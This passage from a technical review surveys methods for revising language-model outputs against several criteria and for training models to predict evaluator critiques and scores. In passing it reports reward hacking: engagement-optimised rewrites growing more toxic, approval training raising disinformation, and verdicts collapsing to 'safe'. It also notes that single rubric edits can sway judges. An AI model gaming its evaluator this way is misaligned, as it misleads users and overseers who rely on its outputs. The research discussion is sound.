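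The evaluator's loss from an error depends on the rule for combining scores. With a weighted sum, overestimating one score by $e$ causes a loss of at most $w_j e$, because a version further behind than that would not have been chosen. Here the limit is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the actual loss is 0.03.

A small error near the limit can do much more harm with minimum levels than with a weighted sum. Suppose the rule is to choose the most faithful version with a toxicity below 0.5, and the model predicts 0.48 instead of 0.60 for the rewrite with long quotations. The rule then selects that rewrite, and the evaluator loses 0.18. The same error would add only 0.024 to the rewrite's weighted sum, too little to change the choice. A model whose toxicity predictions are uncertain can reduce this risk by using a stricter limit than the evaluator's.

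A misread criterion can also change which version a judge prefers. For each of 398 pairs of answers in *Judging in Latent Space*, a language model edited only one criterion in the rubric to favour a particular answer. On average, the edit shifted the preference of a judge trained to use rubrics towards that answer by 4.58 in log-odds, enough to raise an even chance to 99%. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect.

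### Feedback on three criteria at once

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, tested several ways of revising summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They used FineSurE, a method in which a language model checks each sentence against the source and looks for a list of key facts in the summary. The scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{sentences without factual errors}}{\text{all sentences}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts in the summary}}{\text{all key facts}},$$

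$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences that contain a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

The same checks produce the feedback, which lists the inaccurate sentences, the missing key facts and the sentences that contain no key fact. In one example, a tourist with a cough learns in the source conversation that the registration fee is 7 yuan. In the summary, the doctor agrees to see the tourist for that amount. The feedback lists this sentence as inaccurate and lacking a key fact, and lists the registration fee as missing. Deleting the sentence would remove the inaccuracy but still leave out the fee. Changing it to say that registration costs 7 yuan would fix all three problems.

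Yun and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B feedback on only one criterion, on three criteria in turn, or on all three in a single prompt. When the feedback came in turn, the model either started afresh at each step or could see the earlier steps. ReFeed also gives all the feedback at once, but it uses a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to question the feedback and check whether a change harms another criterion. The table gives percentages for summaries of documents from nine domains.

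| Revision method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| In turn, starting afresh | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| In turn, seeing earlier steps | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
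| All at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

ReFeed had the best average score. Revising for conciseness alone significantly reduced completeness, and revising for faithfulness alone reduced it slightly. Revising for completeness alone improved all three scores and did slightly better on average than ordinary feedback on all three criteria. This result is an exception to Yun and colleagues' conclusion that concentrating on one criterion harms the others.

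One likely reason is that the drafts contained fewer than half of the key facts, so completeness had the most room to improve. The definition of conciseness also misses part of the conflict, because it doesn't penalise length. If three of a summary's four sentences contain a key fact, its conciseness is 75%. Adding a sentence that supplies a missing key fact raises this to 80%, even though the summary is longer. A doctor who wanted a summary of no more than 100 words might think the longer version is worse.

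When the model handled the criteria in turn, the last one had the most influence. In a test with more accurate feedback, the method that started afresh at each step scored 63.2% on completeness when completeness came last and 55.3% when conciseness came last. Changing the order changed ReFeed's completeness score by only 0.5 points.

Yun and colleagues also tested two earlier methods designed only to improve faithfulness. The first, from *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), flags sentences with errors, writes a critique of each, and edits the summary with an instruction to change as little as possible. It raised faithfulness from 78.0% to 81.2% but reduced completeness from 46.4% to 42.8%. The other method had a similar effect.

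### Checking whether the feedback is right

ReFeed's model has to check the feedback it receives because automatic evaluators make mistakes. In one example, a nine-sentence summary of a news story about a hospital settlement has one inaccurate sentence, which gives 1888 as the year a doctor began working there. The automatic feedback marks six sentences as inaccurate. A model that followed all of it would change five accurate sentences, or delete them and lose the facts they contain.

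To teach the model to check feedback, Yun and colleagues used a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-preview. They gave it a document, a summary, the feedback, and the best summary of that document by any of 13 models. It had to decide which feedback was valid, revise the summary, and reconsider any change that made the summary worse on another criterion. They kept its work only if the new summary was fully faithful, scored at least 50% on completeness and conciseness, and was better than the original on every criterion.

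This filter requires a revision to reach minimum levels and to dominate the draft. Only about 42% of the properly formatted attempts passed, even though the larger model had seen a much better summary. Some attempts failed because the draft was already fully faithful, which left no room to improve on faithfulness.

ReFeed was less sensitive to poor feedback than the ordinary method of giving all the feedback at once. When Yun and colleagues replaced accurate feedback with less accurate feedback, ReFeed's completeness fell from 62.5% to 60.0%, while the ordinary method's fell from 60.0% to 56.0%. Its losses on the other two criteria were smaller too. With accurate feedback, however, ReFeed's three scores averaged 77.0%, only slightly higher than the 76.6% from revising for completeness alone.

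ReFeed's model had extra training, so the first comparison does not show that questioning the feedback caused the improvement. Yun and colleagues therefore trained another copy of Llama 3.1 8B to use all the feedback without questioning it. When both models had 4,000 training examples and accurate feedback, ReFeed scored 57.1 on a separate composite measure and the other model scored 55.3. But the untrained model scored 57.0, so at that stage ReFeed's training mainly avoided the harm that the other training caused. With nearly twice as many examples, ReFeed reached 57.8.

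The feedback that guided these revisions and the scoring that followed both used FineSurE, so any fault in its definitions would affect both. Llama 3.1 8B wrote most of the feedback, and GPT-4o scored the results. ReFeed also came first under a different scoring method, and when Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer. With Llama 3.1 70B scoring, revising for completeness alone fell slightly behind ordinary feedback on all three criteria.

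Human judgements provide stronger evidence. Three postgraduate students checked revised summaries for 15% of the documents, using the same definitions as FineSurE. ReFeed's revisions averaged 76.7%, compared with 72.5% for revisions based on ordinary feedback on all criteria and 66.9% for the drafts. The students did not assess any single-criterion revisions, so their scores can't show whether combining criteria is better than concentrating on completeness.

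### New criteria for each answer

ReFeed applies the same three criteria to every summary. In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a model instead reads a mathematics or reasoning question and an answer to it, then writes about eight criteria for that answer, covering clarity, correctness and consistency between steps. It also describes what would earn a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion. For each criterion, a second model then gives a score, a reason, a specific edit and a rewritten answer. The edit might add a step that rules out negative values before the conclusion.

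Human raters compared these criteria with a fixed list of nine for 240 answers. For relevance, they gave the new criteria 3.97 out of 5 and the fixed list 3.33. The scores for covering the answer's likely faults were closer, at 4.24 for the new criteria and 4.03 for the fixed list.

The second model did best when it produced both the reason and the edit, improving 73.5% of answers. This fell to 60.5% without the reason and 61.6% without the edit. A version trained to write only the new answer improved 62.4%, so producing just the reason or just the edit was no better than producing neither.

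In the main test, a CriticGen model based on Qwen2.5 7B improved 73.2% of answers and worsened 6.7% of them. Qwen2.5 7B without CriticGen's training improved 69.5% and worsened 10.8%, so it could already improve most answers when given a specific criterion. Two larger models without that training each beat CriticGen on one measure. Ministral 3 14B improved 73.8% of answers, and Qwen2.5 32B worsened 4.3%.

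GPT-5 both guided these revisions and scored them. It wrote the examples that Du and colleagues used to train CriticGen, then judged whether the rewrites were better. The researchers kept only the examples to which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5, but they did not use those two models to judge the final rewrites.

GPT-5 also scored each rewrite only on the criterion it was meant to improve. A rewrite that added a missing step but made the explanation much harder to follow would still count as an improvement on the criterion about missing steps. The method produces a separate rewrite for each criterion, and the experiments don't combine them into one answer. One way to choose between them would be to predict every rewrite's score on every criterion and apply the rules above.

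*Judging in Latent Space* measured how many criteria a model fixes and how many it breaks when it revises. Qwen3 8B revised 240 answers that together met 1,076 criteria and failed 897. With no feedback, it fixed 54.1% of the failures and broke 5.2% of the criteria already met. With written feedback from a judge that had used the rubric, it fixed 78.7% and broke 4.7%. The net gain rose from 429 criteria to 656, almost entirely because the model fixed more failures.

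A different form of feedback also reduced the damage. The researchers trained a judge to reason in compressed internal states, then used another model to turn those states back into text. With this text as feedback, Qwen3 8B fixed 80.5% of the failures and violated only 1.9% of the criteria it had already met. An external evaluator scored all the revisions, but it used the same rubrics as the judges that gave the feedback.

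### Rubrics and general comments on long writing

Long pieces of writing involve more criteria than most summaries, and improving one part of a report or story can unbalance the rest. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches: answering directly, revising with general comments from a language model, and revising with feedback based on a rubric. For the last approach, a small model called RubricGen-4B wrote a rubric from the request. A writing model then revised its draft up to four times, stopping when the draft earned 90% of the available marks. If no draft reached 90%, the highest-scoring draft became the final version.

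The total score is a weighted sum. If criterion $c_k$ has a maximum mark of $s_k^{\max}$, the total is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}.$$

The instructions for writing rubrics specify five to eight levels per criterion and two marks per level, so each criterion has a maximum of 10 to 16 marks. Suppose argument quality is worth 16 marks and style 10. A draft with full marks for argument and half marks for style scores 21/26, or 0.81. A draft with half marks for argument and full marks for style scores 18/26, or 0.69. A criterion's weight therefore depends on how many levels the rubric gives it, which may not reflect how much a reader cares about it.

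All six writing models tested scored higher with feedback from RubricGen-4B's rubrics than when answering directly. Zhao and colleagues also compared these results with those from general comments and concluded that rubric feedback generally improved performance across subjects and requirements. Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds of writing and assessment.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored higher overall with RubricGen-4B's rubrics than with rubrics written by people (0.864 versus 0.838), but lower on meeting length requirements (0.820 versus 0.840). A user with a strict word limit might have preferred the revision with the lower total.

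The evaluator for this test was more independent than CriticGen's. A separate model, built for the writing benchmark, scored the final texts on the benchmark's own criteria instead of the rubrics that guided the revisions. Both sets of judgements still came from language models, which may share preferences that human readers don't have. Four human experts scored texts from models that Zhao and colleagues trained with rubrics, but they didn't score the revisions in this comparison.

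### Engagement, toxicity and false claims

Engagement, or how much people read, like and share a text, is easy to reward but can conflict with other criteria. In 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that when a language model repeatedly rewrote social-media posts to make them more engaging, the posts also became more toxic. They called this in-context reward hacking, in which a model already in use pursues a goal through repeated feedback and causes harmful side effects. A limit on toxicity could have ruled out the worst rewrites.

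However, toxic posts don't always attract more attention. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined social-media accounts run by language models. Accounts that posted toxic content received more engagement overall than those that did not, but 80% of the toxic accounts received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. For the other 20%, toxic posts did far better. A model that only compared accounts might decide to make a post more toxic, although this would probably not have helped most of the toxic accounts.

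El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training for audience approval can also increase false claims. They had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write social-media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who compared pairs of posts, commented on them and chose a favourite. They then trained each model on the readers' choices and comments.

After training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with its earlier posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post, for example, inflated the number of deaths reported in the article. Llama's posts won 52.4%, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The conflict between engagement and accuracy therefore depended on the model. El and Zou also tested sales pitches and election messages. Across all three tasks, harmful content increased in nine of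 the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

The same simulated readers guided the training and measured the gains in engagement. People confirmed a similar gain only for sales, where they preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. It is therefore unclear whether real social-media users would have preferred the new posts. A different model, GPT-4o, screened for harmful content, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

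In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to make 13,508 *New York Times* articles more engaging. On average, the rewrites were also more politically polarising, and the articles whose engagement rose most tended to become more polarising too. GPT-4o-mini also scored the articles, although the researchers checked its scoring against human ratings of about 1,000 articles. Combining the criteria in a weighted sum can reduce this kind of conflict.

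Researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B for engagement alone and another for a weighted combination of engagement and political slant. Both kinds of training made articles more engaging. Training for engagement alone also made them more polarising, while training for the combination did not significantly increase polarisation. Raising the weight on polarisation made the articles less polarising but also less engaging, and the researchers tried many weights to approximate the Pareto front.

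The model trained for both criteria mostly changed features, such as provocative language and the balance of the articles, that had a large effect on polarisation and a smaller effect on engagement. The evidence for this method is less circular than that from the first test, because Gemini, Claude 3 and human raters evaluated the new articles.

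## Training a model to predict its evaluator

A model can choose well between revisions only if it predicts the evaluator's judgements accurately, and models without special training often don't. Developers can collect an evaluator's comments and scores and train the model to predict them. In several experiments this training also improved the model's first attempts, even though the model wrote them without first predicting any judgements. The evidence is strongest for puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and much weaker for writing.

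### Forward prediction

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) applied *forward prediction* to conversation by training a learner to predict what a teacher will say after the learner answers a question. In one example, a story ends with Mary travelling to the kitchen. The teacher asks where Mary is, the learner answers "bedroom", and the teacher replies that the answer is kitchen. The learner can learn from this exchange by predicting the reply, whereas imitating only rewarded answers would teach it nothing here because "bedroom" earned no reward.

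Weston's network reads the story and the question and gives each candidate answer $y_i$ a probability $p_i$. It then receives the answer $a$ that the learner actually gave, and computes

$$o = \sum_i p_i\,\big(v_i + \beta\,[a = y_i]\big).$$

Here $v_i$ is a list of numbers that represents candidate $y_i$, and $\beta$ is another list that marks the answer given. The square bracket equals 1 for that answer and 0 for the other candidates. The network uses $o$ to predict the teacher's reply.

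The sum $o$ contains $\beta$ in proportion to the probability the network gives to the learner's answer. Suppose the right answer is "kitchen", and the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.1. Then $o$ contains $0.9\beta$ if the learner answered "kitchen" and $0.1\beta$ if it answered "bedroom", so the later layers can learn to predict praise in the first case and a correction in the second. The network therefore predicts replies well only when its probabilities favour the right answers, and training on the replies shifts the probabilities towards those answers.

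Weston removes the layers that predict replies before the network answers a new question. The network then gives the candidate with the highest $p_i$, rather than predicting a reply to each candidate and picking the one that would earn praise. This method requires no information that "yes" is better than "no".

In one test, the learner received the teacher's words but no numerical reward, and the answers in its training conversations were right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. A network trained by forward prediction, which means predicting the teacher's response, answered 100%, 98% and 99% of new story questions correctly at those three levels. A network trained to imitate the recorded answers got 90%, 34% and 19% right. On a much larger set of questions about films, forward prediction scored between 53% and 60%, and imitation between 27% and 51%.

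Much of this success came from the teacher's corrections, which in this test included the right answer. When the teacher said only whether an answer was right or wrong, accuracy on the stories was 93%, 54% and 30%. The variety of the recorded mistakes also helped. When about half of them were the same word, "bathroom", accuracy fell from 93% to 68%.

Weston's training answers came from a fixed source. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues trained the learner on replies to its own answers, so its training data changed as it improved. In each round it answered a full set of story questions, trained on the teacher's replies, and moved on to a new set. Its accuracy over six rounds was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the learner was nearly always right, almost every reply was praise, and it could predict praise without being able to answer the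 questions. Its accuracy then collapsed until new mistakes brought back some corrections. Giving praise and corrections equal weight in training kept accuracy at 97% or higher. Having the learner answer at random half the time also prevented the collapse.

Li and colleagues then trained the learner on 1,000 film questions with known answers and paid workers to comment on its answers to 10,000 more. One worker pointed out that "fantasy" is a genre, not a writer's name. Without rewards for the new answers, the learner scored 35.8% on a separate test when trained by forward prediction, 33.3% when trained to imitate known right answers, and 43.1% when trained with both methods. Adding a reward for every right answer raised the combined score only to 44.1%, so the learner had already learned from the workers' comments most of what it could learn from the rewards.

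### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the prediction of critiques with reinforcement learning in a modern language model. Developers can easily obtain critiques during training, but most users want a good answer without having to critique a draft. Song and colleagues therefore looked for ways to use critiques in training to improve the model's first attempts.

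Training has two turns. The model receives a problem $x$ and writes a first attempt $y_1$. An evaluator model then writes a critique $f$ of up to 200 words, which identifies mistakes, suggests improvements, and ends by stating whether the attempt was correct. The problem, first attempt and critique form a new prompt $x'$, from which the model writes a second attempt $y_2$. The model is told not to mention the critique, so that the second attempt could also serve as an answer to the original problem. Each attempt earns a reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The exchange normally ends early if the first attempt is correct.

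Rewarding both attempts is not enough, because a model can get better at following critiques without getting better at working without them. Song and colleagues tried two additions. The first is feedback modelling, in which the model also learns to predict the critique. Let $\pi(f \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the model would write critique $f$ if asked to criticise attempt $y$ at problem $x$. The feedback-modelling loss is

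$$L_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h -\log \pi(f_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big],$$

where $h$ counts the turns. In the two-turn experiments only the first critique counts. The loss is small when the model finds the evaluator's actual words likely. A word to which it gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a word to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. Training then maximises

$$J - \lambda L_{\text{FM}},$$

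where $J$ is the expected total reward for the attempts and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls how much the prediction matters. Training treats the attempt as fixed when it adjusts the prediction, so this term does not encourage the model to write answers whose critiques are easy to predict. Whether such training fosters reward-seeking in other ways is a separate question.

The other addition is self-distillation. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another. Here the model learns to imitate itself as it was when it had the critique. It writes a second attempt in response to $x'$, and training makes that text more likely, or less likely if it was poor, as a response to $x$ alone. With $N$ pairs of attempts at the same problem, each second attempt has an advantage

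$$A_i = R(x, y_2^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_1^j),$$

and the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla \log \pi(y_2^i \mid x).$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the parameters that would most increase the quantity after it. Suppose two of eight first attempts and all eight second attempts are right. The average reward for the first attempts is 0.25, so every second attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and training makes all of them more likely as first answers.

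Reinforcement learning more often compares each attempt with the average for the same turn. In the example, the second attempts all earned 1, so each would have had an advantage of 0 and the model would have learned nothing from eight correct solutions. If each second attempt has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right about two-thirds of the time. Comparing second attempts with the first attempts avoids this problem and worked better in the experiments.

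Song and colleagues also left out a standard correction. The second attempts come from a model that has seen the critique, so an unbiased estimate would multiply each advantage by $\pi(y_2 \mid x)/\pi(y_2 \mid x')$. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. Its logarithm averaged 142 on one set of competition problems, or a factor of more than $10^{61}$. Versions of the method that kept a limited form of the correction trained less stably and performed worse.

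### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The model in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that the trained model got right without receiving a critique. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. In Binary Matrix, it finds each cell's distance to the nearest zero in a grid of ones and zeros, and in Shortest Path it finds a route around obstacles. For MATH500 and AIME24, which contain competition mathematics problems, the model was trained on DeepMath, a large collection of difficult problems.

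| Test | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

On two of the puzzles, both methods more than doubled the score from ordinary training. A program checked the answers, so the model solved more puzzles rather than just writing in a way that Qwen3-235B would rate highly. Binary Matrix was an exception because rewarding both attempts was nearly enough by itself.

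The gains were large partly because ordinary training could get stuck. On Shortest Path, the model learned to answer that no route existed, whatever the grid looked like. The reward didn't show what was wrong with this answer. In one example, the model received a critique explaining that it could move down from the second cell, and it found the route on the next attempt. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves.

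The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Feedback modelling added 7.8 points on MATH500 compared with ordinary training, and 4.1 points with a different set of training problems. The gain on AIME24 was 1.6 points, which is about half a problem because the test has only 30.

Language models scored all the writing, with no human judges. On stories, scored from 1 to 10, ordinary training reached 6.83, feedback modelling 8.40 and self-distillation 8.80. Rewriting the prompt without training the model reached 8.25, so most of the improvement didn't require changing the model. The same trained models also attempted other kinds of writing, such as business and legal documents, which GPT-4.1-mini scored using a rubric for each task. Ordinary training scored 5.92 on these, feedback modelling 6.39 and self-distillation 6.71, while rewriting the prompt lowered the untrained model's score.

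The trained models still benefited from real critiques, especially in mathematics. After feedback modelling, the model scored 63.6% on MATH500 on its first attempt and 79.3% on its second, after it received Qwen3-235B's critique. Part of this increase comes from stopping when the first attempt is right, so that revision can't make a correct answer wrong. Even so, the critiques clearly contained useful information that the model had not learned. On Knights and Knaves, the critique raised the score by only three points, to 91.0%.

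Song and colleagues used one evaluator throughout and measured the quality of the answers, but not how closely the predicted critiques matched the real ones. Their results show that learning to predict critiques can improve answers. They do not show how well the model would predict a different evaluator or one whose criteria had changed.

### Why predicting critiques might help

Song and colleagues explain why learning to predict critiques improves a model's answers, even though the loss never shows the model a corrected solution. They compare how much a model can learn from critiques and from rewards early in training. If the model succeeds in only a small fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of its attempts, most attempts earn no reward and provide no direct guidance. They show that, for any given change to the model, the signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt (the useful information relative to random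 variation) is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}$. It therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ attempts to tell whether the change would help. On Binary Matrix, where the initial success rate is 0.1%, that is about 1,000 attempts.

The model may learn only a few things even from its successful attempts. A language model turns each text into an internal representation, a long list of numbers that it uses in later calculations. Song and colleagues show that training on rewards can leave this representation almost unchanged in some directions. Training the model to predict critiques can change it in those directions, because even failed attempts receive critiques, and different mistakes lead to different critiques. For example, to predict that a critique will identify an argument as circular, the model has to represent the difference between circular and sound arguments, which could then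 help it write sound ones.

The mathematics depends on idealised assumptions. Song and colleagues assume that the attempts always come from the untrained model, although in practice the attempts change throughout training. They also use a simplified model, in which the score of each possible answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and assume that critiques are informative in exactly the directions in which rewards are not. From these assumptions they prove that predicting critiques changes the representation in those directions. They do not prove that this change leads to higher rewards, and the evidence for that comes only from the experiments.

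The theory mostly fits the results. The largest gains came on puzzles that the untrained model almost never solved, and the gains were smaller on MATH500, where it already succeeded more than a third of the time. AIME24 fits less well, since its initial success rate was only 2.5% and critiques barely helped. Its problems may be too hard for a model of this size, even with better guidance.

### Using the predicted critiques

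When no evaluator is available, a model trained to predict critiques can write an answer, predict the evaluator's critique, and use the prediction to revise. Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of this on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Training to predict critiques increased the improvement from revision, which is small in models without that training. The improvement levelled off after a few rounds with or without the training.

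In mathematics, rewarding the model's own critiques according to whether the next attempt was right worked no better than giving them no reward. Adding the feedback-modelling loss produced a clear improvement, possibly because the evaluator's critique gives the model a target for every word, whereas a reward for the revised answer doesn't show which part of the critique was useful.

The levelling off is unsurprising because a model's own critique contains no outside information. A real evaluator can still point out mistakes that the model overlooks, as the large gains from real critiques on MATH500 suggest.

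### Predicting a score after the answer

A model can learn to predict a score or a verdict instead of a whole critique. In *post-completion learning*, which Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, the model finishes its answer, writes a marker, and then continues with an evaluation of the answer and a prediction of its own reward. The prediction earns a reward of its own,

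$$R_c = 1 - |R_{\text{pred}} - R_{\text{true}}|,$$

which is highest when the prediction is exact. Suppose the only other reward is 1 for a right answer. A model that answers correctly and predicts this earns 2 in total. If it answers wrongly, it earns 1 for predicting its failure and 0 for predicting success. It therefore gains from recognising a mistake, but still gains more from avoiding one.

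The model also learns from examples, some of which are ordinary solutions. In others, GPT-4.1 answers a question and evaluates its own answer. The researchers keep these examples only if the evaluation is accurate, but the answer can be wrong because the examples teach the model how to evaluate. When people use the finished model, it stops at the marker, before writing an evaluation, so answering takes no extra computation.

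On a test of school mathematics, three small models averaged 64.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 67.9% with post-completion learning. Without the reward for accurate predictions, they averaged 66.1%, so predicting the reward accounted for about half of the gain. Results were similar on a test of general reasoning, where average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 75.1%. On a third test, the average gain was only 1.1 points, and the smallest model didn't improve. All three tests have a single correct answer, which makes the evaluator much easier to predict than one with several unstated criteria.

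Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, trained models to write a longer judgement after the text, which they call *post-thinking*. In their safety experiments, a small language model continues a passage of text, sometimes an unsafe one, and then explains whether its continuation is safe. A separate judge model has already assessed the same continuation. The combined loss is

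$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \omega L_{\text{judgement}}.$$

The first part raises the probability of continuations the judge prefers relative to ones it rejects. The second raises the probability of the judge's explanation and verdict after each continuation. The weight $\omega$ was 5.

Across five safety tests, an average of 94.6% of the trained model's continuations were safe, compared with 91.1% for a similar method without judgements. Tan and colleagues conclude that learning to judge also made the writing safer, but their comparison on the hardest test doesn't support this. When they removed only the training on judgements, 54.5% of continuations were safe, almost the same as the 54.0% with it. General writing quality was slightly lower than with the earlier method.

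The judgements were more useful for choosing between continuations. When the model wrote eight continuations for each passage and selected the one it judged safest, an average of 98.2% of the selected texts were safe. On the hardest test, selection raised the share of safe texts from 54.0% to 73.5% for the model trained to judge, but did not help a model without that training.

Tan and colleagues also ran into a problem that Li and colleagues had found ten years earlier. As the continuations became safer, nearly all the training verdicts were "safe", and the model began to give that verdict regardless of the text. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, it called fewer than 10% unsafe. Training only on pairs of judgements, one safe and one unsafe, prevented this and brought the accuracy of its verdicts to about 86%. Any method of this kind has to keep showing the model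 bad outputs after it has mostly stopped producing them.

For mathematics, Tan and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a judge model's written judgements, then rewarded its verdicts directly. A verdict earned 1 if it matched the result of a program that checked the answer and 0 if it didn't, with a small penalty for giving no verdict. Single-answer accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42.8% to 52.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 47.7%, but the model trained on judgements went through more stages of training, so the difference may not come entirely from the judgements.

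With eight answers to each problem, selecting the one the model judged best scored 60.9%, while taking the most common answer scored 63.1%. Weighting each answer's votes by the model's verdicts scored highest, at 65.3%, so the verdicts improved on voting only when combined with it. The judgements had a median length of 84 tokens, compared with 815 for a solution.

The verdicts were most reliable when the model checked an answer by a different method from the one it had used to find it, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. When it worked through the problem again, it could repeat the same mistake and approve the result. The skill did not transfer to multiple-choice science questions, where the verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. In one example, the model assumed that another option was correct and rejected the right answer for not matching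 it.

Instead of a verdict, the model can give a degree of confidence. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues had Qwen3 4B state a number $c$ between 0 and 1 after each solution, and rewarded it with

$$1 - (c - r)^2,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of problem, it earns the most on average by stating 0.7, so the reward encourages calibrated predictions. Declining to answer when confidence was low improved the accuracy of the remaining answers by up to 15%.

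### Predictions from recorded conversations

Many companies have records of how users reacted to a model's answers, but these records don't show how the users would have reacted to different answers. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, describe this problem for a sales assistant. If developers change its instructions and it gives a new answer $y'$, they can't use the recorded reaction to the old answer $y$ to check whether the change helped. They would need the user's reaction to $y'$, which is a counterfactual judgement.

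They can, however, check a prediction of the reaction to $y$. In *future-feedback prediction*, a model reads the conversation up to the assistant's answer and predicts whether the user's next message or action will show that the problem was solved. Training revises the written instructions for making this prediction and leaves the model unchanged. Another model studies the mistaken predictions and proposes a limited edit, which is kept only if it improves accuracy on held-out conversations. Yoshida and colleagues refined a rubric in a similar way, but by predicting a reviewer's comments rather than a customer's reaction.

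After these edits, the model correctly predicted more than 75% of reactions on a set with roughly equal numbers of solved and unsolved problems. Zhao and Jiang appear to have used the same conversations to select edits and to measure the result, which would inflate this figure somewhat. They also left out users whose silence was hard to interpret, some of whom may have given up in frustration. The data are private, and Zhao and Jiang don't report how many conversations the test included.

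People can read and edit the instructions, unlike knowledge stored in a network's parameters. One rule is that a user who says "OK" may only be acknowledging the message. Another is that advice about changing a setting must include something definite, such as a value or a date for checking the result. Advice to watch for several days and then adjust as appropriate would fail this rule. Developers could turn such rules into instructions for writing answers, but Zhao and Jiang didn't measure whether that would improve the answers.

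Using the predictor to choose new answers has the same risk as revising to satisfy a guessed rubric. An assistant could add a value and a date to every piece of advice without solving more problems, and the predictor might still predict that users would be satisfied. Zhao and Jiang therefore recommend a final test with real users before a company adopts new instructions.

### The effect of score-only training on written feedback

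Training a model to predict scores can make its written comments worse. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Score Prediction*, a study of automatic essay marking. Their model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads a school essay, writes feedback for the student, and then predicts the score that human markers gave. The reward for the score is

$$r_{\text{score}} = -\frac{|s - \hat{s}|}{\alpha M},$$

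where $s$ is the human score, $\hat{s}$ is the prediction, $M$ is the range of possible scores and $\alpha$ is 0.1. For essays with scores from 2 to 12, an error of one point costs 1. The feedback doesn't appear in this formula, so vague or false comments cost nothing if the predicted score is right. When Jin and colleagues trained the model with this reward alone, the quality of its feedback fell.

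To prevent this, they built a checklist of 166 yes-or-no items for the essay topics in their data. The items cover whether the feedback deals with the important aspects of the essay, supports its claims with evidence from the text, describes the essay accurately, and is safe for a student to read. A judge model applies the checklist, and the total reward becomes

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{feedback}},$$

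where $r_{\text{feedback}}$ is the share of items satisfied and $\lambda$ is 1. Running the judge at every step would be expensive, so the procedure normally checks the feedback once every 30 steps. If the share is 0.8 or less, the judge stays on until the feedback improves.

The resulting model predicted scores better than the other language-model methods in the comparison, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.803. GPT-5.5, which served as the judge, rated the model's feedback about as good as its own. The study did not include the students' own revisions, so it doesn't show whether the better feedback would have helped them write better essays.

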